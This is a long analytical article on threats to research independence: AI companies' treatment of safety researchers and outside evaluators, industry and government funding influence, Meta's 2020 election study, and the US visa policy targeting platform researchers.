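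Korbak and colleagues made a similar argument in their letter, writing that everyone is "left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get people fired. On X, Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

The evidence that staff have gone quiet is weaker than the argument that they might. It comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and were describing former colleagues. Dissent at OpenAI was not rare before the firings. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that took up Wang's idea of "pacing" AI development. A fall in such signatures, or in the number of employees who contact evaluators, would be firmer evidence of a chilling effect. Warnings like Wang's could also make staff more afraid to speak, even if they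 are wrong about the company's reasons.

OpenAI could remove most of the doubt without discussing the three researchers by telling staff which facts they may share freely with an evaluator, which need approval, and who can approve them within a day. A written list would also make it easier to punish real breaches fairly, because nobody could claim that the usual practice had been different. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) likewise presented the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

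### What evaluators may see and publish

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors could see. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. In mid-November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic had published its own terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*.

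| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over reports | No veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

Anthropic's terms look stronger for METR, whose six staff can pursue a question much as an employee could. An assessor with a fixed scope may be unable to pursue evidence that leads outside it. But OpenAI spread its access over four organisations, which makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

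How much a company can redact depends on what it considers confidential. It has a fair claim to remove a training method that rivals could copy, but a much weaker claim to remove the fact that a safety test failed, though a manager could call both confidential. Readers are better protected if the report marks each cut and the evaluator is allowed to say whether the cuts change the report's conclusions.

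OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A few weeks may be reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that engineers are still fixing. With a delay of several months, the report could appear after a newer model has replaced the one it describes, or after legislators have voted. Assessors can presumably refuse, but those who hope to be invited again have a reason to agree.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials US regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar daily access but less power, because the law requires banks to admit examiners, while METR is inside Anthropic by the company's consent. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report therefore risks not being invited back.

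Money can create a second kind of dependence. METR has had a policy of taking no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, so one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by a rival. That gives readers a reason to look closely at Goodfire's findings about either company, though it doesn't show that they are biased.

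### Company review of in-house research

Evaluators at least have agreements about publication, but researchers employed by an AI company usually need its approval before they publish anything. The review is ordinarily meant to catch trade secrets, unpatented inventions and private data. Disputes begin when reviewers also consider whether a paper will embarrass the company.

The best-known dispute is over Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and colleagues inside and outside Google wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They argued that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy and that the models absorbed prejudices from text nobody had checked. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied that she would arrange a date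 to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had reviewed the paper and how. Google ended her employment at once and called this accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that the authors had submitted it one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru to a standard it did not normally apply. The OpenAI case lacks a similar comparison with the company's normal practice.

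The paper came out in March 2021 anyway. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was one of its lead authors, and Google had no authority over her. According to the acknowledgements, seven people did the work, and an employer required some of them to remove their names. Outside co-authors can therefore keep a finding from being suppressed, but only if the work doesn't depend on the company's data.

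In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and that a manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper. Such requests may be harder to detect than a blocked paper, because the research is still published and readers never see the earlier draft.

Similar complaints later came from staff who left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign its exit agreement, told *Fortune* (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, amid claims that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. One of them,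 the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

OpenAI responded that its role had grown beyond research. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was itself releasing the technology. A spokesperson said that the economics team had expanded its work. *Wired* relied partly on unnamed sources, and economists leave jobs for many reasons. But the possible loss matters because OpenAI has records of how people use ChatGPT at work that no university economist could collect. If it publishes only the encouraging results, governments will underestimate how many jobs are at risk, even if every published number is correct.

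### The Anthropic whistleblower

In October 2026 CBS News ran its report on the OpenAI firings with a video about testimony by an unnamed "Anthropic whistleblower". This is almost certainly Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. CBS had already interviewed him for *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) named three whistleblowers, of whom only Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The others were Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind.

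Coxon told the council that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", an approach he thought suitable for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. He said AI could bring great benefits, but on the current path he considered it "more likely than not that humanity loses control", possibly ending in human extinction (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). He asked for transparency and safeguards.

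Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified at the same hearing and said they were focused on safety. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's principle is defensible, but legislators deciding how strict to be need some idea of the size of the risk, and Coxon was willing to give them an estimate. His estimate is still a personal judgement rather than a measurement, despite his work at Anthropic.

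Coxon mostly gave his opinion of where the industry was heading. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in the Axios article *Scoop*. Whistleblowers usually reveal hidden wrongdoing, so the word fits him only loosely. Keeping mostly to opinion probably made him safer, because a confidentiality agreement covers what a person learned at work, not their view of the future.

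Coxon was also safer because he had already given up his stock options by leaving. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he resigned two months before they would have vested. Anthropic therefore could not use them to keep him quiet afterwards. The company had also promised in 2024 not to enforce non-disparagement terms over safety concerns.

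Public support helped too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Anthropic would have found it awkward to punish a former employee for a view its leaders partly shared. Hubinger's reply also shows that at least one senior employee felt able to criticize the company openly, though junior colleagues may not feel as secure.

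The law probably mattered less. New York's general whistleblower statute covers former employees and protects testimony to elected local bodies about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But it is unclear whether the statute would cover a dispute between Coxon and a company based in California, or whether a forecast about the whole industry is specific enough. Coxon appeared at Menin's request, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported, and the invitation gave him a public platform but no immunity.

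The council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines when AI companies break the law. That money could make up for lost equity, but the bill would pay nothing for a warning like Coxon's, which didn't accuse any company of a specific offence. Menin also invited current employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially. They know about models that Coxon has never seen, but they would have to trust the council to protect their names, and an employer might still recognize them from the details they gave.

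## Company and government money in AI research

Researchers outside AI companies have no employer there to fear, but many still depend on money from companies, governments or foundations.

### How money works without an order

Funders can influence research before there are any findings to suppress, by choosing which questions to fund. A company that receives a hundred proposals can fund the ten whose questions it likes and then not interfere with the work. The results may all be honest, but the other ninety questions get less study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". The effect can grow over a career, because well-funded researchers publish more, win promotion and go on to judge other people's papers.

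A company can also pay for good research into causes of a harm other than its own product. Coca-Cola funded work on the link between inactivity and obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter supported experiments with labels that discourage users from sharing falsehoods. Such experiments are useful, but they direct attention to users' behavior and away from how the companies designed their feeds.

Control over data also gives companies leverage over researchers, and companies may act against those who collect their own. At New York University, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy built a browser extension that let volunteers send them the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that they shut it down. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its library of political advertisements. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy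 in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A commission official replied that the settlement did not forbid good-faith research in the public interest. Edelson said Facebook had acted hours after learning that the team was studying misinformation about the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The timing suggests a connection, but Facebook had been objecting to the extension for ten months.

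AI researchers often test commercial models through ordinary customer accounts, so a company can stop their work by closing those accounts. In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to close the accounts of people doing good-faith safety research.

Large experiments also take more computing power than most universities can afford. A researcher who has received free credits from a company and expects to ask for more next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Others hope for a job in industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. A doctoral student who hopes to do the same may avoid a thesis topic that could put off employers.

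The head of an institution has more to lose than any one researcher, since a single donor may support many people's work. In 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran a team studying monopolies at New America, a Washington think tank, published a statement praising a European fine against Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. *The New York Times* reported that Schmidt expressed his displeasure, and that New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, then told Lynn by email that his team had to leave. She wrote that the content of his work was not the reason, but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole". Google denied any part in the decision.

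Such documents rarely become public. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) suspect there was a similar fear at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that got about a third of its money from industry. They say the institute kept largely quiet about ethical problems involving its funders, but concede that the funding may not be the reason.

### Counting the ties

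Abdalla and Abdalla also made an early count of AI academics who had received company money. They looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish from public information, 77, or 52%, had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had written about AI ethics, 19 of 33 had. The funding of the other 118 professors could not be established, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The count predates ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed.

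Newer studies count papers instead of people, and their results depend on what they treat as a company tie. Gnewuch and Ruas searched the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that large technology companies had funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined authors' employers in 58,687 papers on natural language processing. At least one author was affiliated with a company on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Neither study tested whether company money or employment changed a paper's results. Readers can also see an author's employer on the paper and take it into account.

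Readers can't take a researcher's ties to industry into account if nobody discloses them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counted a paper as tied to industry if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, any author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money, or written a paper with one of their employees. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one. Of the 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

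A small group of prominent people accounted for most of the company ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but those who had written six or more of the papers studied almost always did. Among academics who had edited such papers for the journals, 34% had one. An editor looking for an experienced reviewer with no company ties would therefore have few to choose from.

The definition is broad enough that someone who wrote a paper with a Google engineer three years ago may count as tied when writing about Facebook. But the search also missed a great deal. The team checked editors' CVs and found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

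These studies come closest to showing an effect on content when they examine the choice of topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more ties than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and fewer in research on how platforms themselves work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers from AI companies and universities. It counts six company papers and 16 academic ones on how AI systems influence human behaviour, none of them about addiction. Companies may have steered researchers towards safer topics or chosen people who already preferred them. But the academic papers did not cover addiction either, which suggests that company employment is not the whole explanation.

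None of the studies of AI and platform research described here compares funded and unfunded studies of the same question, which would be needed to show that money changes findings. Medical researchers have made this comparison many times, and industry-funded studies more often reached favourable conclusions, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for clinical trials.

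### Meta's study of the 2020 US election

Some research is possible only with a company's cooperation. Matias, Waldrip and Lazer (2026), in *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science*, examined studies of technology platforms in three leading science journals. They found that 34% relied on special arrangements with companies, so nobody can repeat those studies without special permission.

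In 2020, Meta (then called Facebook) agreed to study the US election with outside academics led by Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin. The team changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram, for instance by removing political advertisements or showing posts in chronological order, and measured whether their political attitudes changed. It published the first four of about 17 planned papers in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments in which changes to the feed altered what people saw but had little effect on their attitudes.

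CSMaP, Tucker's research centre, described the rules of the collaboration in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, confirms that Meta could not block any result.

| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Research questions and designs | The academics, but Meta could reject a design as illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy |
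| Money | Meta paid for the study; the academics took no pay from Meta |
| Raw data on individual users | Meta |
| Analysis and wording | The lead academics |
| Publication | The lead academics |
| The Facebook feed during the study | Meta |

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, independently observed the project and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the research was trustworthy but should not be a model for others, and that the academics had "independence by permission".

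Wagner's main concern was access to the data. The academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never held the individual records. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One group of academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another group on the project had a different kind of network data, which they could have used. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld this information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

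Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. This order made practical sense because experiments were quicker to analyse and appealed to leading journals, and the academics agreed to it. But as a result, many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook had done little harm. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarization. The academics disagreed with Meta's interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Wagner pointed out that no serious scholar had blamed social media alone.

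Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". In a published assessment quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Wagner concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected their independence. The rules support Meta's claim that the researchers were independent in their writing, but also Wagner's that Meta influenced what they could study.

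In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues raised a statistical objection. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's own researchers used a 10% threshold when they reported that Facebook benefited well-being. The election project used a stricter standard. One of its experiments found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a probability of 1.5% before correction. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised that figure to 7.6%, so the team treated the result as not significant. Meta's looser standard for benefits is a better target for criticism than the correction, which is good practice because anyone who tests 20 outcomes at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

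### The dispute over the feed

A more serious problem came to light in 2024. In one of the experiments, published in *Science* by Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues, some Facebook users saw the newest posts first while others kept the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. But Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper did not report them.

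In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that readers could therefore mistake a feed under emergency measures for the normal one. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between election day on 3 November and early March.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let the untrustworthy share in the time-ordered feed be 100, so that the algorithmic feed averaged 59.1. The experiment lasted 91 days, and the last 51 fell within the period of the 24% drop. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop, the normal algorithm's share, f, satisfies

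(40f + 51 × 0.76f) / 91 = 59.1

which gives f ≈ 68. The normal algorithm would then have cut untrustworthy content by about 32% instead of 41%. It would still have done better than the time-ordered feed, but by less than the paper suggested. The estimate is loose, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

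Guess and colleagues replied that their conclusions stood and that they had warned in the paper that results might differ with another algorithm, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The editor decided that the paper needed no correction, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* relayed.

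There is no evidence that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and the disputed election gave the company an obvious reason to act. But the academics had publicly registered their plans in advance, while Meta was free to alter the product they were measuring. An AI company could similarly update a model while outsiders are testing it.

### Government money

Public and nonprofit funders supported 51% of the AI conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, about five times the share that large technology companies supported. A government that withdraws its money can therefore affect more research than any company, and it can also frighten private donors away.

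The Stanford Internet Observatory, which wound down after a congressional inquiry and litigation, was mostly privately funded. In June 2024 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that its founding director had left, that Stanford had not renewed its research manager's contract and that legal defence had cost the university millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure, and said the founding grants would soon run out and it was looking for new support.

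Both explanations may be true. Grants often expire, but finding new funding for a team under subpoena is harder, since a new donor might have to pay for lawyers or receive a subpoena too. Knowing which donors declined, and why, would help separate the two causes. Two weeks after *Platformer*'s report, the Supreme Court rejected a related case about government contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue. By then most of the observatory's staff had left or were looking for other jobs.

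Since 2025 the federal government has also cancelled research grants. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring, many on diversity and some on misinformation.

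The government argues that elected officials may decide what taxpayers fund. That is a good argument about new grants, since no researcher has a right to one. Cancelling a grant halfway through does more damage than refusing one, because the researcher has already hired students and turned down other work. US law gives agencies wide freedom to set priorities but limits their power to use money to punish a viewpoint. When an agency ends hundreds of grants with similar letters, it can be hard to tell whether it is setting priorities or punishing a viewpoint.

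A laboratory that sues over a cancelled grant may not recover the money before its staff leave. The Ninth Circuit upheld only part of the order that had reinstated University of California researchers' grants. In August 2025, in a case about health research, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project.

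Federal agencies can influence AI research by changing their priorities, without cancelling any projects. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent a new agreement to outside partners of its AI Safety Institute. The agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and it asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Partners could still study fairness elsewhere, but they knew it was no longer a priority for the institute. Governments can also control money they do not provide, as India does through its licences for foreign funding.

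### Philanthropy and estimates of AI risk

Groups that avoid both company and government money usually turn to foundations, and in AI safety a few donors dominate. The largest has been Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is another major donor. A group that loses one of them has few others to ask. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The collapse had nothing to do with anyone's research findings, but it showed AI safety groups how vulnerable they were to losing a major donor.

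Critics argue that this money favours high estimates of risk, because the donors believe advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics quoted in the article feared the fellows would draw attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative ones.

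The charge doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Forty say 1%, forty say 5% and twenty say 25%, for an average of 7.4%. A foundation hires 30 of them, choosing those who take the problem most seriously: 15 from the highest group, 10 from the middle and 5 from the lowest. The average among the people it pays is

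(15 × 25% + 10 × 5% + 5 × 1%) / 30 ≈ 14.3%

Nobody has changed their mind, yet a legislator who hears only from funded experts will meet an estimate almost twice as high.

It is uncertain whether real funding works this way. People who think a risk is small are less likely to want to study it, so safety researchers would probably give higher estimates of the risk than their colleagues no matter who paid them. Open Philanthropy has also paid for views it did not share. In 2023 it awarded a prize to David Wheaton's essay *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, which argued against one of the main reasons for fearing advanced AI. It also helped fund a forecasting tournament in which experienced forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts.

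Some of the donors' investments could instead make grantees more lenient. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. A safety group that depends on either man's money may feel free to warn about AI in general but hesitate to criticize Anthropic.

### Funded researchers who publish criticism

Academics often reply that they criticize the companies they depend on, and there are good examples. David Lazer of Northeastern University was one of the academics who worked on Meta's election study. In 2026 he, Matias and colleagues reported that other researchers could repeat only 26% of the platform studies the team examined, and criticized reliance on the kind of company access that the election study had used. Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom, who co-wrote the 2026 count of undisclosed ties, belong to a research centre that has taken money and computing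 credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies in the count. They disclosed this in the paper.

One of the first papers from Meta's election study was also awkward for the company. It found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw very different political news, and claimed that the algorithm widened the gap. Critics thought the academics working with Meta had been too hard on it. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, objected that the evidence did not support the claim about the algorithm.

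These cases show that company support does not always silence researchers, but not how much criticism goes unvoiced. Lazer and the other outside academics had also refused Meta's money, a choice that Wagner thought researchers at poorer institutions could not always afford.

Permission to use data can matter as much as money. Bagchi and colleagues challenged the election study with data that Meta had supplied, and Meta neither funded nor reviewed their work. But when they published in September 2024, Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022, so they could not have used it to check the feed before the 2024 presidential election.

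## The US visa policy on researchers who study online platforms

The US government can pressure foreign researchers through their visas as well as their grants. In 2025 the State Department began using this power against people who study or moderate online platforms, saying they help censor Americans. Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy in July 2026, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that it probably violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

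### Two powers and their limits

The Immigration and Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State keep a foreigner out if there is "reasonable ground to believe" that the person's entry or planned activities could seriously harm US foreign policy. A parallel provision makes foreigners already living in the country, including lawful permanent residents (green card holders), deportable on much the same ground.

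The Secretary may not normally use either provision against people because of beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. But the Secretary can make an exception by personally determining that someone's presence would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest. The Secretary must then give the person's name and the reasons to four committees of Congress.

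Congress meant the override to be rare. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), legislators wrote these provisions to replace Cold War rules that let officials exclude people for their politics. A congressional report said the government should use them "sparingly" and gave the example of the former Shah of Iran, whose admission had endangered Americans abroad. The coalition alleges that Secretary of State Marco Rubio failed to notify congressional committees in time when he used these powers in December 2025. It offers no direct proof, and the judge did not rule on the allegation.

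### From foreign officials to researchers

The policy began with a memorandum that the State Department approved on 23 May 2025 and Rubio announced five days later. It restricted visas for foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" censorship of protected expression in the United States, and for their immediate families. Most of its examples were acts of government power, such as threatening to arrest people for what they did on American platforms, fining the platforms or detaining their employees. In July the department revoked the visas of Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who had ordered the social network X to shut down in Brazil, and of several of his colleagues.

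The department's cable of 2 December extended the policy to people with no government power. It covered applicants for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, which technology companies use heavily. Consular officers were to search applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from abuse and fraud. If they found any, they were to "pursue a finding" that the applicant was ineligible. Someone who had labelled false posts for Facebook, or made sure a platform reported child abuse material to the police, could now be refused a visa to work in the US.

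Three days later the European Union fined X about $140 million under its platform law. Under Secretary of State Sarah Rogers sent Rubio a memorandum of possible responses, which recommended finding two permanent residents of the United States deportable. One was Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies hate and false claims online. Rubio found him deportable on 19 December, and four days later announced he was barring Ahmed and four other Europeans from the country. The coalition's complaint records the work Rogers cited against each of them.

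| Person | Position | Work that Rogers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Imran Ahmed | Head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate | A report on twelve leading sources of anti-vaccine content; support for the EU's platform law |
| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index | A report on hate speech; joining an EU code of practice on disinformation |
| Josephine Ballon | Co-head of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse | An interview on the television programme *60 Minutes* |
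| Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Co-head of HateAid | A petition to give researchers access to platform data |
| Thierry Breton | Former EU commissioner | A letter reminding Elon Musk, the owner of X, of his duties under EU law |

The twelve people in Ahmed's report included Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary. Ahmed had received no direct notice of Rubio's decision. He sued the day after the announcement, and on 25 December a federal court in New York temporarily barred the government from arresting or detaining him. Rubio wrote that the department would expand the list "if others do not reverse course".

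### What the witnesses described

The coalition formed in 2022 after Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University, and has nearly 500 members in 47 countries. Its executive director, Brandi Geurkink, described the policy's effects on the organisation in a sworn declaration to the court. Besides the noncitizens who withheld their names from its report, some members living in the United States skipped its September 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared border officers would not let them back in. The coalition had already stopped holding events in the United States that summer because members abroad were afraid to travel there.

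People also became guarded at the events that went ahead. Geurkink said many have stopped signing in, keeping a shared record of their work or telling absent colleagues what they know. This may do more damage than people staying away, because a researcher who has found a way to detect fake accounts would normally want others to test and use it.

The research director who moved away from content moderation is a permanent resident whom the court papers call Member A. Member A used to campaign openly with the coalition for online safety and access to platform data, but now helps only behind the scenes. They also stopped writing opinion articles and missed a European conference on content moderation for which they had helped organise a workshop.

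The Coalition for Independent Technology Research described six other members anonymously. A professor with an H-1B visa published a book about disinformation in the United States but held no public events to promote it. A software developer avoids mentioning in talks that their tools could help identify misinformation. An adjunct professor who had designed a course on how online harms affect children left the country.

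American citizens changed their work too. Rebekah Tromble turned down speaking invitations to protect her noncitizen students, and also gave up much of her research on misinformation and harassment. She no longer assigns noncitizens to her remaining projects, so she has to do more of the work herself.

The coalition also spent money and time on the problem. It planned two summits for 2026, one in the United States and one abroad, so that nobody would have to cross the US border. This added tens of thousands of dollars to its costs. The coalition also postponed workshops to teach researchers how to obtain and use platform data.

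### How common the silence is

A sworn account is good evidence of what one person stopped doing, but it doesn't show how many others did the same. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also had few first-hand accounts from noncitizens living in the United States. The filings it received in March 2026 include declarations from Member A and from Emma Briant, the propaganda scholar at Notre Dame. Most of the other anonymous stories appear only as allegations in the complaint.

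The complaint does allow a rough minimum for the coalition's own members. It puts the number of noncitizen members in the United States at 30 to 40 and describes seven people who changed their behaviour, including the one who had just left. If all seven accounts are true, the share is at least

7/40 ≈ 18% to 7/30 ≈ 23%

The real share is probably higher, because the most frightened members stayed out of the complaint. But these figures are weak evidence about researchers outside the coalition. The coalition defends researchers against retaliation, so it may attract people who already expect trouble, though its public campaigning may keep the most cautious researchers from joining.

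A better estimate would compare the talks and publications of noncitizens and citizens in the same field before and after December 2025. Even that could understate the effect, since citizens such as Tromble have also cut back. Another test is whether researchers speak and let themselves be named publicly again now that the court has suspended the policy. That would support the witnesses' explanation, since Member A told the court they would be much more likely to associate publicly with the coalition again if the policy ended. Continued silence would be harder to interpret, because people may wait until they know the policy has ended permanently.

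### The government's arguments and the judge's answers

The government described the policy as a defence against foreign governments that censor Americans. Boasberg accepted this as a legitimate aim. He thought the action against the Brazilian judges fitted it, and called Breton's case "at most a closer case". At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that a person with no ties to a foreign government who merely argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy".

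Judge Boasberg asked how this fitted the December cases. The lawyer replied that he did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five people. Boasberg answered that the government could not announce them as examples and then disown them. He added that a foreigner who wanted platforms to moderate less had no comparable reason to worry. The policy therefore punished one side of a debate, which the First Amendment almost always forbids.

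The government could have put more weight on HateAid's official role. Under EU law HateAid is a "trusted flagger", an organisation that regulators appoint to report illegal content to platforms. That role does link it to a foreign government, but a flagger cannot fine a platform or order it to delete anything. The link would also not explain the action against Ahmed.

The government's lawyers also denied that there was a single policy to challenge. They said the May memorandum dealt only with visas and Ahmed's case was a separate, individual decision. This mattered because immigration law sends most challenges to individual deportations through immigration courts. But Rubio had written that his decision on Ahmed rested on the "same foreign policy objectives" as the May announcement, and Rogers had told Congress that Ahmed was a target of the policy. A government lawyer conceded that the objectives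 were the same but maintained that the decision was "not based on the policy itself", which the judge called "a distinction without a difference".

The government's lawyers added that noncitizens could object if the government tried to deport them. Boasberg replied that people who keep quiet to avoid deportation never reach a hearing where they could object. If he had accepted the government's argument, people whom the policy had frightened into silence could not have challenged it.

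The government also argued that the coalition's injuries were self-inflicted, since nobody had ordered its members to stay at home or withdraw their names. The judge saw "some force" in this argument. But a plaintiff can sue over harm that predictably follows from a government's action, and Rubio had publicly told others doing this work to change course, so he could hardly treat their compliance as a free choice.

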